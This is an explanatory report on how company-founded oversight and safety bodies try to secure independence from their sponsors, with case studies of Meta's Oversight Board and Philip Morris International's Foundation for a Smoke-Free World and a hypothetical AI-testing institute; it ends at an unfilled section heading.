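# Safety bodies founded by one company or founder: how they try to secure independence, and whether the safeguards hold

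## What makes a body independent of the company that founded it

Some companies have founded and funded bodies to check the company itself or to set standards for its whole industry. Meta, which owns Facebook, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The tobacco company Philip Morris International paid for a foundation to study how to end smoking. Among AI developers, OpenAI has a nonprofit above its business, Anthropic has given a trust the power to elect directors, and in September 2026 three laboratories were planning a joint standards authority. All of these companies want outsiders to accept judgments that would have little credibility if the companies' own employees made them.

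Such a body starts with almost nothing of its own. The sponsor, meaning the company or person that founds the body and supplies most of its initial money, usually also supplies its staff, data and first board. This isn't sinister, since a new institution has to get its people and money from somewhere. But the sponsor can later withhold most of this support by ending its funding, recalling its staff or restricting access to data. If it filled the first board with friends, they will tend to pick more friends.

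Staff can affect a body's independence more than its legal documents suggest. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless Altman returned and the board resigned (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Altman returned two days after that, and only one of the directors stayed on. The board had kept its legal power to fire a chief executive, but it could not run the company if nearly all the staff left.

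### Six questions

An arrangement can protect independence well in one respect and not at all in another, so it helps to ask the same questions about each arrangement.

1. Who appoints the board, and who can remove its members? Removal matters as much as appointment. A director whom the sponsor can dismiss at will has a reason not to annoy it.
2. Who pays, and who can stop paying? Some sponsors offer irrevocable funding, which is money they cannot take back once they have paid it in. They may still decline to pay more.
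3. Who can veto what? A useful answer names both the holder of the veto and the decision it covers.
4. Who can change the rules? If the sponsor can rewrite the charter next year, the answers to the other questions hold only until then.
5. Who has standing, the legal right to ask a court to enforce a promise, a trust or a charter?
6. What staff and information does the body have? Part-time experts who read only what the company sends them will miss whatever it leaves out.

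Lawyers have a few tools for making a body more independent of its founding company, and most arrangements combine two or three. Delaware law comes up often because Facebook created the Oversight Board's trust under it and Anthropic incorporated there.

### The charity and the attorney general

An American charity must use its money for its charitable purposes, but it has no owners, so there are no shareholders to check that it does. State attorneys general can go to court on the public's behalf, whatever the charity's legal form. The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, traces this role to early English law. Beneficiaries of a private trust could take a bad trustee to court, but a trust for a broad public good usually had no specific beneficiaries to do so. The attorney general, the Crown's senior lawyer, therefore went to court for the public.

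The duty binds the charity's assets and the people who run it. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, most attorneys general can pursue directors who breach their duties and can dissolve the organization. In California, Government Code section 12591 bars courts from modifying or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case. But the draft restatement of charity law excerpted in The ALI Adviser leaves discretionary decisions, such as the choice of new members, to the board. An attorney general who objects has to persuade a judge that someone broke the law.

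Who else may sue depends on the state. In the Massachusetts case *Hatt v. McGraw*, people with museum memberships tried to stop the museum from disposing of artworks. The court held that only the attorney general could sue over mismanagement, and that even full corporate membership would not have given them that right. According to the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, courts in other states have generally adopted a looser rule that also lets a co-trustee or a person with a "special interest" in the trust sue. California goes further and allows suits by the charity's own directors and officers, and by anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. It also allows suits by "relators", private people who have the attorney general's permission to sue. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maintaining Standing* explains that a relator pays all the costs, and that the attorney general can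 take over the case or drop it at any point.

In much of the country, then, enforcement depends on one public office, and many of these offices are tiny. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed them in 2013 and 2014 and counted about 355 lawyers and other staff across 48 jurisdictions. Almost a third of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post. Those figures are old, but there is little reason to think things have improved. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), written by ten serving charity officials, reports that state resources have stayed largely flat, while the tax authorities approved more than 300,000 new charities from 2020 through 2023. Sponsors who attach conditions to their gifts have a related problem. Goodwin, in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, notes that charities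 often spend restricted gifts on something else, and that attorneys general find it virtually impossible to keep track. An attorney general will probably make time for a charity that controls a famous company, but a small testing institute cannot count on the same attention.

### The purpose trust

A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. *Independence With a Purpose*, by Thomas, Duda and Maurer, explains why courts long refused to enforce such trusts. In an ordinary trust, one person gives property to a trustee to manage for a beneficiary, who can sue if the trustee mismanages it. A purpose trust has no beneficiary who could sue. Courts tolerated a few exceptions outside charity, typically for the upkeep of graves, the care of animals and the saying of masses, provided the trustee was willing to carry out the purpose.

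Delaware now allows noncharitable purpose trusts for any purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", with no time limit, whereas the model code that many states have adopted ends them after 21 years. These trusts have no beneficiary, so Delaware law instead provides for an enforcer, who can take the trustees to court. The trust deed can name an enforcer, and Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint one if the deed does not or if the last enforcer is gone.

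The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and covers trusts regardless of when they were created, also lets the deed give exclusive standing to the enforcer or some other person. A sponsor that writes the deed can therefore choose the only person who may complain, and the statute does not stop it from choosing itself. By default, an enforcer owes fiduciary duties, which legally require it to act loyally and carefully, and someone whose interest goes beyond that of the general public can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The deed can override both defaults. Because the trust's purpose need not be charitable, the attorney general's authority over charitable assets might not apply to it.

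The purpose itself is harder to change. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) allows this in only two ways. One applies when the purpose has, for instance, become unlawful. The other is modification by written consent, which by default requires every serving enforcer to agree or to confirm in writing that they do not object.

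All of this binds the trustees and the trust's property, but it does little to bind the sponsor, which has given some money and may have promised nothing else. If the body needs the sponsor to provide data or obey its rulings, it must secure that in a separate contract.

### The public benefit corporation

Another approach is to change the duties of the company's directors. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' profit, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter.

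The duty gives directors wide discretion. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies it with any decision "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so those people cannot sue. Stockholders can sue if they together hold at least 2% of the shares, which is a $1 billion stake in a private company worth $50 billion. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold becomes 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, which makes it far easier to sue a company that size. The plaintiffs are still investors, who may have bought shares for reasons unrelated to the mission. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to stockholders, unless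 its charter or bylaws require publication.

PBC status alone therefore gives outsiders very little. It does protect directors who already want to put the mission first, so it matters who chooses them.

### The special voting share

A special voting share has little or no economic value but carries one defined power, such as electing directors. Three rules in the Delaware Code allow and protect such shares. The *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue classes of stock with whatever voting powers its charter states. The *Directors and Officers* subchapter lets the charter give one class the right to elect one or more directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. The *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter gives the class its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights.

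A company's charter can create a special share that makes its holder a guardian, meaning a person or board with legal power to put a stated mission above the interests of the sponsor or the investors. The charter binds the company to respect the share's rights, and the holder can sue as a stockholder if it doesn't. Anthropic's Class T stock, which its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds, is one example. It links a purpose trust to a public benefit corporation by letting the trustees elect directors, who run the company.

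A guardian that holds the share may still lack competence or courage. Somebody also has to appoint the guardian, so the first of the six questions now applies to the guardian.

### The board that chooses its own successors

One common way to seek independence is a self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their successors. The sponsor picks the first members and then, in principle, loses influence over the board as they retire. Hospitals and other nonprofits have long used such boards.

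Such a board has few people to answer to, and a California case shows how that can go wrong. Debra Turner sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, which her late partner had founded. She alone opposed a settlement with his disinherited son, and in May 2017 she sued four fellow directors over it. That November the four nominated and seconded one another for re-election. Nobody nominated Turner, so she lost her seat, and two lower courts then threw out her case because she was no longer a director. Chief Justice Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, reversed them for a unanimous California Supreme Court. If losing the seat ended the lawsuit, she reasoned, directors could get rid of any case against them by voting the plaintiff off the board. She added that the attorney general alone cannot police charities adequately. (The court had to take Turner's account as true at that stage,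 so it did not decide whether the others had retaliated.)

The ruling protects a dissenting director in California, but it doesn't help a board whose members all agree with each other or with the sponsor.

A body's independence also depends on who can change its rules. By default, a simple majority of the governing body can amend the charter of a Delaware nonstock corporation, the usual form for a nonprofit there, so three directors out of five would be enough. A founder can guard against this by writing a charter that also requires the corporation's members to approve amendments, or that requires a larger vote of the board. Under the Delaware Code, removing a requirement for four votes out of five itself takes four votes out of five.

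### The transfer covenant

Sponsors often say they will give up control later. A transfer covenant is a binding promise to hand over control, assets or board seats at a set date or event. It is binding because it is made to another party who can enforce it. If a company announces in a blog post that its institute will be fully independent in three years and then changes its mind, usually nobody has a right to take it to court. If it signs a contract with the institute, the institute can sue, provided the institute's board is willing to sue the company that funds it.

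A sponsor can make its promise stronger by making it to someone less dependent on the sponsor, as OpenAI did when it made commitments to two attorneys general. A company can also write the transfer into its own charter, as Anthropic did. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside counsel, describes a schedule on which the trustees' share of a five-seat board rises from one director to three as time passes or the company reaches fundraising milestones. If the promised assets already belong to a charity, California allows anyone with a contractual interest in them to sue, but this helps a successor body only if it already has a contract.

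Vague triggers are the obvious weak point. "When the institute is ready" leaves the sponsor to decide what ready means. A date does not.

### Whose veto?

Lawyers call the power to block a decision by withholding consent an approval right. Who holds this veto matters most, because it can let the company block the body's decisions or let the body block the company's. People who praise or criticize these arrangements often say only that "there is a veto", without saying who holds it.

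A sponsor's veto limits what the body can do. Facebook kept some vetoes when it set up the Oversight Board's trust. Thomas and colleagues report that the trustees need Facebook's consent to change how they invest the trust's money, and that Facebook must agree to any terms about its data in board members' contracts. Startup investors routinely get similar powers, taking board seats and the right to veto major decisions along with their shares.

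A body can limit what its sponsor does if it can veto the company's decisions. A safety board that can stop a product launch has this power. The Oversight Board has something close to it, since its rulings on appeals about users' posts bind Facebook.

Safeguards for independence mostly try to limit what the sponsor can veto and give the body a veto of its own. Counting the approval rights in a charter is useless for judging whether they succeed, because the sponsor may still hold every right that matters. Some sponsor vetoes are justified, since a company has good reason to control who sees its users' private messages. But a veto over the terms of data access, which may seem administrative, can also keep evidence from the people who need it.

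A veto lets the body stop a launch, but the body cannot use it to make anyone do the safety work that would justify one. The veto is also of little use if the body learns of the launch only when the public does. Investors may also insist on a failsafe, a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders change or end the body's powers, including its veto, without its consent. Anthropic's arrangement includes one.

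### An invented institute

Suppose an AI company founds an institute to test AI models, including the company's own. The company appoints one of the board's five directors. The other four choose their own successors, and the company cannot remove them. The company also cannot veto what the institute publishes. The institute employs sixty people and spends $20 million a year, of which $18 million comes from the company under a three-year grant and $2 million from other donors.

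In month 27 the testers find a serious flaw in the company's newest model. The company's director argues against publishing the finding but loses the vote four to one. So far the safeguards have worked as intended.

But the grant ends in month 36, and the institute has to know by about month 30 whether the money will continue, so that it can warn its staff and landlord if it won't. The four independent directors are therefore deciding the wording and timing of a report that would damage the company in the same few weeks that they are asking it for another $54 million. If the company refuses, the institute's income falls to a tenth of what it was, enough to pay about six people. The company doesn't have to threaten anything. If it truthfully says that it is reviewing its budget, the directors can infer that a damaging report might lose them the grant. Their duty to keep the institute running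 also gives them a respectable reason to prefer a milder or later report.

None of the legal tools covers this. The company has broken no promise, because it never promised to renew. No one has misused charitable money, so the attorney general has no case. Irrevocable funding offers limited help. Even if the company had paid the full $54 million on the first day, only $9 million would be left at month 30, enough for six more months.

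The company does have a reason to renew the institute's funding. If it ends the funding just after an unfavorable report, people will conclude that the report was the reason, and the company will lose the credibility it was paying for. I expect this to restrain some sponsors.

Outside scrutiny protects a body's independence only if the body publishes its report in full. If the board softens the findings before publication, outsiders see no conflict with the funder and have nothing to object to.

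Each remedy either takes the renewal decision away from the company or puts time between a disagreement and the loss of funding. The company could agree to give two years' notice before it stops paying, so that a refusal in month 30 would not end the funding until month 54. It could sign a contract to renew the grant unless an outside arbiter finds that the institute has misused the money, which would let the institute sue if the company stopped paying without such a finding. Or it could pay for an endowment. If the institute draws 4% a year, replacing the $18 million annual grant would take $450 million, or twenty-five years of grants at once. The institute also needs continued access to the company's models. If that access expires in month 36 too, its sixty staff will have nothing to test, even with a full endowment.

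## Meta's Oversight Board and the trust that pays for it

Meta's Oversight Board is a real body with several of the invented institute's problems. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can take a case to the Board after losing an appeal inside Meta (called Facebook until 2021), and Meta can also refer difficult cases. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which affect far more posts than any single ruling. The Board had 20 members from around the world in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

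### From Meta to the Board

Meta pays for the Board indirectly, through the Oversight Board Trust, a Delaware purpose trust that it set up and funded in October 2019. A day later the trust formed a company, Oversight Board LLC, which it wholly owns. The company signs contracts with the Board's members, pays them and employs the staff. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) presented the trust as a way to protect the Board's ability to decide independently.

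The trust has two kinds of trustee. A corporate trustee, originally a trust company owned by the bank Brown Brothers Harriman, keeps and invests the money. Three to six individual trustees make most of the other decisions. They also manage the LLC, so they help decide how the Board spends the money. The LLC's agreement (Oversight Board, 2023) bars them from interfering in the choice of particular cases or in the rulings.

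In June 2025 the Board's co-chairs joined the trustees as managers of the LLC. They now help write the budget and choose the executive director. Stephen Neal, who chairs the trust, wrote in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that the change would bring strategy, budget and operations together. The change gives members more control over their own staff, but it also means that up to five of the people who judge Meta's decisions now have to plan around Meta's next payment.

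### Who appoints and who removes

Meta appoints the individual trustees, chooses their chair, and can remove them fairly easily. Under the version of the trust agreement posted by the Oversight Board (2025), a new trustee serves two years and then any number of three-year terms. Meta can order a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term or the opening months of a three-year term. The posted text gives that opening period as "sixtwelve (612)" months, probably because someone changed six to twelve and left both in. If twelve is right, Meta can dismiss a trustee at will during half of every three-year term.

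At other times Meta needs grounds to remove a trustee, such as an indictment or a formal police complaint accusing the trustee of serious misconduct. The trustees can also remove a colleague by majority vote. Trustees are paid $200,000 a year and the chair $220,000, before adjustment for inflation, so a trustee may well want to stay on good terms with the company. Meta does not seem to have used its power much, though. The same six people were trustees in August 2023 and in June 2025.

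Meta has less say over the Board's members, because the Board largely selects its own. Facebook promised in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) that it would pick a small first group, who would help to choose the others, and that the Board would then lead the selection of future members. Under the Board's bylaws of June 2025, which keep to that plan, a committee of members proposes candidates and the full Board votes on them. The trustees, whom Meta appointed, then have thirty days to appoint or reject the winners, acting as managers of the LLC. Members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most, and can expect renewal if they have done the work their contracts require.

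A member can lose a seat mid-term only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a ruling. People the company consulted in 2019 worried that it would be able to remove members, and Facebook (2019) responded by giving that power to the trust. Meta now advertises that it can't fire Board members, which is true, but it can replace the trustees who can. The bylaws also require the managers to get the individual trustees' consent before they remove anyone, but the same people hold both posts, so this adds little protection compared with the requirement to show a breach of the code.

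### Which rulings bind Meta

The Board's ruling on a particular post binds Meta, which must carry it out within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on those only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity.

The Board's recommendations do not bind Meta, and neither do its policy advisory opinions, which answer broad questions from Meta. The company must respond publicly within sixty days, but it can reject the Board's advice.

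The Board cannot review WhatsApp or Messenger messages, or listings on Facebook's marketplace. Meta can also declare a case ineligible if the post is unlawful in a country connected to it and a ruling to allow the post could lead to "adverse governmental action" against the company. That exception could be broad, since a government can act against Meta in many ways.

Meta also controls much of the evidence. For every case it must give the Board the post, basic facts about who posted or reported it, the history of its decisions and its reasons for the final one. The Board can ask for more, but Meta may refuse for technical, legal, privacy or safety reasons, or if it determines that the information is "not reasonably required". Some of these refusals will be justified, but this arrangement lets Meta judge what information the Board needs to review Meta's own decisions.

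Probably no one could force Meta to obey a ruling. The bylaws call the rulings binding, but in the trust agreement Meta says only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a Harvard law journal article, argues that the rulings "technically bind no one". The trust agreement has no section naming an enforcer, and even if a Delaware court appointed one, the enforcer's power over the trustees might not extend to how Meta handles a post. Meta's main reason to comply is that open defiance would waste what it has spent on the Board's credibility.

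### Who can change the rules

Four documents govern the Board. If they conflict, the trust agreement takes precedence, followed by the company agreement, the charter and the bylaws. The rules for changing these documents are complicated, but they show where each side can block the other.

| Document | Who can change it | Whose consent they need |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | Individual trustees | Meta |
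| Company agreement | Individual trustees | Any manager whose role would change |
| Charter | Individual trustees | Meta and a majority of the Board |
| Bylaws, Article 1 (the Board) | Two-thirds of the Board | Individual managers, and Meta for changes to case review |
| Bylaws, Article 2 (Meta's duties) | Meta | Individual managers, and two-thirds of the Board if it would lose a power |
| Bylaws, Article 3 (users' appeals) | Meta | Individual managers |
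| Bylaws, Article 4 (trust and LLC) | Individual managers | Meta and the corporate trustee |

(The corporate trustee and individual trustees must also agree to some changes that would add to their own duties.)

Meta cannot use the bylaws to take away a power it has given the Board unless two-thirds of the members agree, and it cannot change the charter without the agreement of a majority. These rules protect the Board's most important power, its rulings on posts. But Meta has an equally firm veto over changes to the trust agreement and the charter, so the Board cannot expand its role without the company's consent. Meta can also change the procedure for users' appeals without a Board vote, as long as the individual managers consent. Under the bylaws, nobody may withhold consent unreasonably.

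### Cases and recommendations

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, of which Meta referred eight. It decided 65 cases, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of those 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which are short rulings the Board issues when Meta has already admitted a mistake and reversed itself. The Board has published more than 200 decisions since it began work, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, and critics complain that they can take months. With so few rulings, the Board has to rely on its recommendations to change how Meta treats most users.

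By August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. Its annual report gives a success rate of 74%. The Board's own staff calculated this figure, and it includes recommendations that Meta was still working on, as well as some that Meta described as things it already did. News outlets often round the figure to 75%, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* wrongly states that Meta implemented about 75% of the recommendations.

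The annual report's breakdown is more useful. Published information showed that Meta had fully carried out 60 recommendations and partly carried out 47. Meta reported progress on another 89. For 47 more, it said it had acted or already did what the Board wanted, but it published no evidence. It declined 46 and omitted or reframed 26. (The first four groups make up 77% of the total, slightly above the headline rate, perhaps because the two counts have different dates.) Outsiders could therefore confirm at least some action on 107 recommendations, about a third, and full implementation of fewer than a fifth.

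Even a third is a fair amount of influence, since Meta was free to ignore every recommendation. Meta began labeling AI-generated and altered content in May 2024, after the Board's ruling on an altered video of Joe Biden. Following another recommendation, it lets users avoid a penalty for a first minor offense by completing a short lesson. Nearly 3 million people started one over three months in early 2025.

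Meta also ended its near-blanket ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to refer to people it lists as dangerous. The word had led to more removals than any other single word. After the change, the Board's data team counted 19.5% more daily posts containing it. The team only compared posts before and after the change, so events in the region could account for some of the increase. It is also hard to know how much Meta would have done without the Board, particularly on AI labels.

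### Decisions that Meta kept for itself

Meta decides when to ask for the Board's advice, and can withdraw a request without the Board's consent. In May 2022, it withdrew its request for guidance on how to moderate content about Russia's war in Ukraine. The Board called this "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022).

A much larger test came in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end fact-checking in the United States, relax its hate speech rules and stop looking proactively for many kinds of violation. Engadget reports that Meta did not consult the Board, although these were some of the biggest changes to its content rules since the Board began work.

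The Board's binding power did not help here, because the Board decides cases under Meta's own policies and values. When Meta loosens a rule, the Board must start from the looser rule. It can still criticize Meta, and in April 2025 it complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*). It also objected that Meta had shared no public information about any human rights review beforehand.

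Critics asked what the Board was for if Meta could make such decisions alone. Engadget put the question to Paolo Carozza, a law professor on the Board, in *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*, and he answered that the Board was already working on the rewritten hate speech policy. Later in 2025, Meta did ask the Board for an opinion on expanding Community Notes globally, and the Board accepted the request, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta had already replaced fact-checkers in the United States with this system, in which users add context to one another's posts.

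*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* makes the broader charge that the Board depends on Meta, describing a body that "exists at the whim of its creator". The Board and Meta reply that the trust keeps the company at a distance, that members choose their successors, and that nobody can dismiss them for a ruling. Carozza adds that Meta accepts a level of public scrutiny "that other companies have not yet embraced". These replies are accurate, but they mostly address whether Meta can dictate a ruling, which the rules make hard. Meta can still ask for less advice, ignore what it gets or pay for a smaller Board.

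### The money, from 2019 to 2028

Meta announced an initial $130 million in funding in 2019. In July 2022 it committed another $150 million over three years. According to the Oversight Board, the trust stressed at the time that this money was irrevocable and could be used only for the trust's purpose.

Accounts of the next commitment, in 2024, differ. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), citing a Board blog post, puts it at at least $30 million "allocated annually" for three years, or at least $90 million in total. Neal's foreword to the annual report describes a single $30 million contribution that would keep the Board running through 2027. One possible explanation is that the trust planned to spend at least $30 million a year, partly from money it already had. If so, Meta paid in much less than most readers of the Reuters story would think.

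In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who described a significant funding cut that year and expected more in 2027 and 2028. Meta had told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Staff were preparing for another round of layoffs, and Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions. Later that month Engadget reported, also from an unnamed source, that Meta had paid only half of a reduced sum for 2028.

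These reports look credible, although the anonymous insiders may hope that publicity will save their jobs. Meta's spokesperson said that the company had already committed to funding the Board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed", which does not rule out a cut. The Board's spokesperson confirmed that it was discussing its future with Meta.

Meta cannot take back money it has put into the trust, so a cut in 2026 suggests that it had not yet paid in all of that year's funding, even though the annual report described operations as funded through 2027.

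On May 28, 2026, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced a "top-up" that would secure the Board's work through 2028, but gave no amount. A later version of Reuters's story put it at $13 million. Heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* called the payment a surprise, which it was after the reports in April. But Meta had claimed in April that it had already committed money for 2028, so the "additional" funding may include money it had already promised.

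If the $13 million is meant to cover all of 2028, the Board will have 43% of the earlier minimum of $30 million a year. If it is only the unpaid half of the 2028 money, the full amount would be $26 million, still below that minimum. The trust may have savings that soften the drop, but the Board will probably have to work with fewer people in 2028.

### What irrevocable funding protects

Because the trust's funding is irrevocable, Meta cannot suddenly withdraw it to punish the Board. When the Board criticized Meta's new policies in April 2025, the company could not take back the money in the trust. Meta may swap assets in the trust for others, a right that exists for tax reasons, but the trustees must confirm that the replacements are worth as much. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfill its purpose, the remaining money goes to organizations that protect free expression,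 and Meta helps choose them.

The protection has probably made the Board more willing to criticize Meta. It kept doing so after the top-up. In September 2026 it warned the company against abolishing independent fact-checks as Meta prepared to test Community Notes in 16 countries, according to a German news report, *Meta* (2026). In October the Board's co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of an Instagram account for "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump, and of Brazil's elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches for removing the content, Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*. A Board afraid of losing its funding might have kept quiet so soon before an election.

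But no document obliges Meta to keep paying. Under the trust agreement, the trustees may recommend more funding, which Meta may provide or refuse in its "sole and absolute discretion". The only further payment Meta must make is for the managers' insurance, if the trust cannot afford the premiums. Under the bylaws, Meta commits to at least six years of funding upfront, then decides on any later funding after reviewing the trust's reports on the Board's effectiveness. If Meta dislikes the Board's work, it can therefore wait until the money runs low and decline to add more.

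There is no good evidence that Meta cut the Board's funding as a punishment, though the effect on the Board's budget is the same whatever the motive. Meta was moving moderation work from people to automated systems and saving money for AI infrastructure, so it may have lost interest in the Board.

An endowment would have protected the Board in either case. If the trust could have invested the whole $280 million from 2019 and 2022 and spent 4% a year, it would have about $11 million a year indefinitely, close to the $13 million that Meta added in 2026. Spending $30 million a year on the same terms would require $750 million. The Board instead spent much of its capital on a larger operation, which let it hear more cases in its early years, but it now needs Meta's approval every few years to stay open.

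Besides providing money, Meta supplies the case files, answers the Board's questions and builds the software that members use to review appeals. The bylaws require this support but allow the resources and teams to vary over time. They set no minimum number of cases that Meta must refer.

### The search for other clients

A second paying company would make the Board less dependent on Meta. Platformer reported that Meta has long encouraged the Board to look for other funding. Members have become especially interested in AI companies, whose chatbots raise questions about speech and harm that the Board has dealt with for years. After Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, the Board posted an essay by Board member Suzanne Nossel arguing that Claude also needed independent oversight. Nossel denied that she was pitching the Board to Anthropic.

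The search has not yet succeeded. Carozza described talks with AI companies as "really preliminary" in December 2025. A source told Engadget that some companies had privately signaled interest, but none had done so publicly by April 2026. The question of outside work was still unresolved when Meta added money to the trust at the end of May, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026).

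Meta is one of the obstacles to the Board working for AI companies. The Board raised the idea with Meta in the fall of 2025, because it would mean changing the Board's governing documents, and Meta had not agreed by the following April. Meta had readily approved such changes before, when the trust funded a new organization to settle moderation disputes in Europe. AI companies are a harder case because Meta now competes with them. Board members have spent years learning how Meta's moderation systems work, often from confidential briefings, and Meta has a legitimate interest in keeping that knowledge from its rivals.

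The trust's stated purpose does not rule out work for other social media companies, since it covers content decisions on "one or more online platforms". But the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company, move money to another trust or amend the charter. One option under discussion in April was for the trust to break with Meta and create a new body to serve other platforms, which Meta would also have to approve under the current agreement. Meta could permanently give up these vetoes by signing a written release, which would cost it no money and would let the Board look for customers on its own.

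## The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and its one tobacco sponsor

When the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World launched in September 2017, the cigarette maker Philip Morris International (PMI) promised it about $80 million a year for twelve years, or $960 million in all. The foundation said at the time that it was seeking money from other sources and expected to get it, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Foundation commits to end smoking* (2017). By the end of 2025, no other large donor had appeared.

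The foundation gives grants for research on ending smoking and for helping tobacco farmers grow other crops. Its founder and first president, Derek Yach, had been a senior official at the World Health Organization (WHO). He had helped develop the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the main international treaty on smoking.

Public health researchers had reason to be wary of the foundation because American cigarette companies had been funding research bodies with neutral names since the 1950s. These bodies drew attention away from the harms of smoking and later misled the public about passive smoking. Lawsuits closed three industry-funded organizations in the late 1990s, and a federal court then barred US tobacco companies from creating new ones. PMI could still start one because the litigation did not bind it (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023, *Document analysis of the Foundation for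 a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*).

### The promises on paper

The foundation promised to set its own research agenda, govern itself, own its data, publish freely and guard against conflicts of interest. Its charter committed it to research free from the influence of any company that the results might affect. PMI had no seat on the board and no vote on who joined it. The directors elected new directors and could remove a colleague with or without cause. PMI therefore had less formal power over appointing directors than Meta has over appointing the Oversight Board's trustees. Yach told the treaty's secretariat that the foundation had "fully insulated itself" from the tobacco industry.

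Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone checked these claims in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’*, published in *Tobacco Control*. They read the charter, bylaws, pledge agreement and the foundation's website as it stood in July 2018. Yach had said that no director could have ties to tobacco companies, but they could not find that rule in the governing documents. The bylaws treated a stake in a tobacco company as a conflict of interest, but the other directors could vote to waive it without outside review. A director had to chair the committee overseeing the science, and the board could dismiss any committee member.

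Yach chose the first directors himself. Two of the six serving in July 2018 had worked for PepsiCo, as he had, and only one seemed to know much about tobacco, from promoting alternative crops in Africa. Two directors with medical or health expertise had already left. One of them resigned after "pressure and personal attacks from critics of the Foundation", according to the board's minutes, so the critics' campaign probably contributed to the lack of expertise they complained about.

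The documents reveal loopholes, but they cannot show whether anyone used them or how the directors behaved. One of the three researchers had also criticized the foundation before, as the article discloses. But their main objection would stand even if the foundation had closed every loophole. Yach and PMI had settled the foundation's purpose in private, before it had a board, and Yach then drew his salary, about $923,000 in 2020, from PMI's money.

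### The price of changing course

PMI had to keep paying only if the foundation had not "rescinded, amended or modified" its purpose and worked exclusively toward it. *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World: How it Frames Itself*, on the website Tobacco Tactics, quotes this condition. The University of Bath research group that runs the site is among the foundation's main critics. The purpose included studying alternatives to cigarettes and advancing "tobacco harm reduction", which means moving smokers to less dangerous sources of nicotine. PMI sells some of these, such as e-cigarettes.

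The McCabe Centre, an Australian group that works on law and cancer, pointed out that two-thirds of the directors could vote to change the foundation's purpose, but that doing so would put all the money PMI still owed at risk. It also thought the purpose left no room for work on preventing people from starting to smoke, or on helping them quit without another product. That is a strict reading, since the purpose also covered "how best to achieve a smoke-free world". Still, a director who wanted to fund research on higher cigarette taxes would have had to consider how PMI might read the purpose.

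Donors often restrict grants to a purpose, usually harmlessly, but this restriction came from the foundation's only donor, PMI, and suited its plans for new products. PMI could not veto particular grants, but it could end its payments if the foundation changed its purpose, which in practice came close to a right to approve any such change.

In September 2020 PMI and the foundation rewrote the pledge agreement. The new version described the foundation as free only from PMI's "improper influence", where the old one had said "influence". It added that nothing prevented the foundation from exchanging information with PMI to advance its purpose. Cohen, Gilmore and colleagues, in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (BMJ, 2021), took this as clear evidence that the foundation was not independent.

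The change can be read more mildly, since donors and grantees normally talk to each other and a ban on any influence, "direct or indirect", was hard to square with a grant that had conditions. But the foundation had spent three years citing its governing documents as proof of its independence. No public evidence shows that PMI demanded the new wording, but the foundation was in a poor position to refuse it. The same agreement cut PMI's planned payments for 2020 through 2029 from $800 million to $370 million. That month the foundation lost 14 employees, about 38% of its staff, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World People*.

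### What PMI paid

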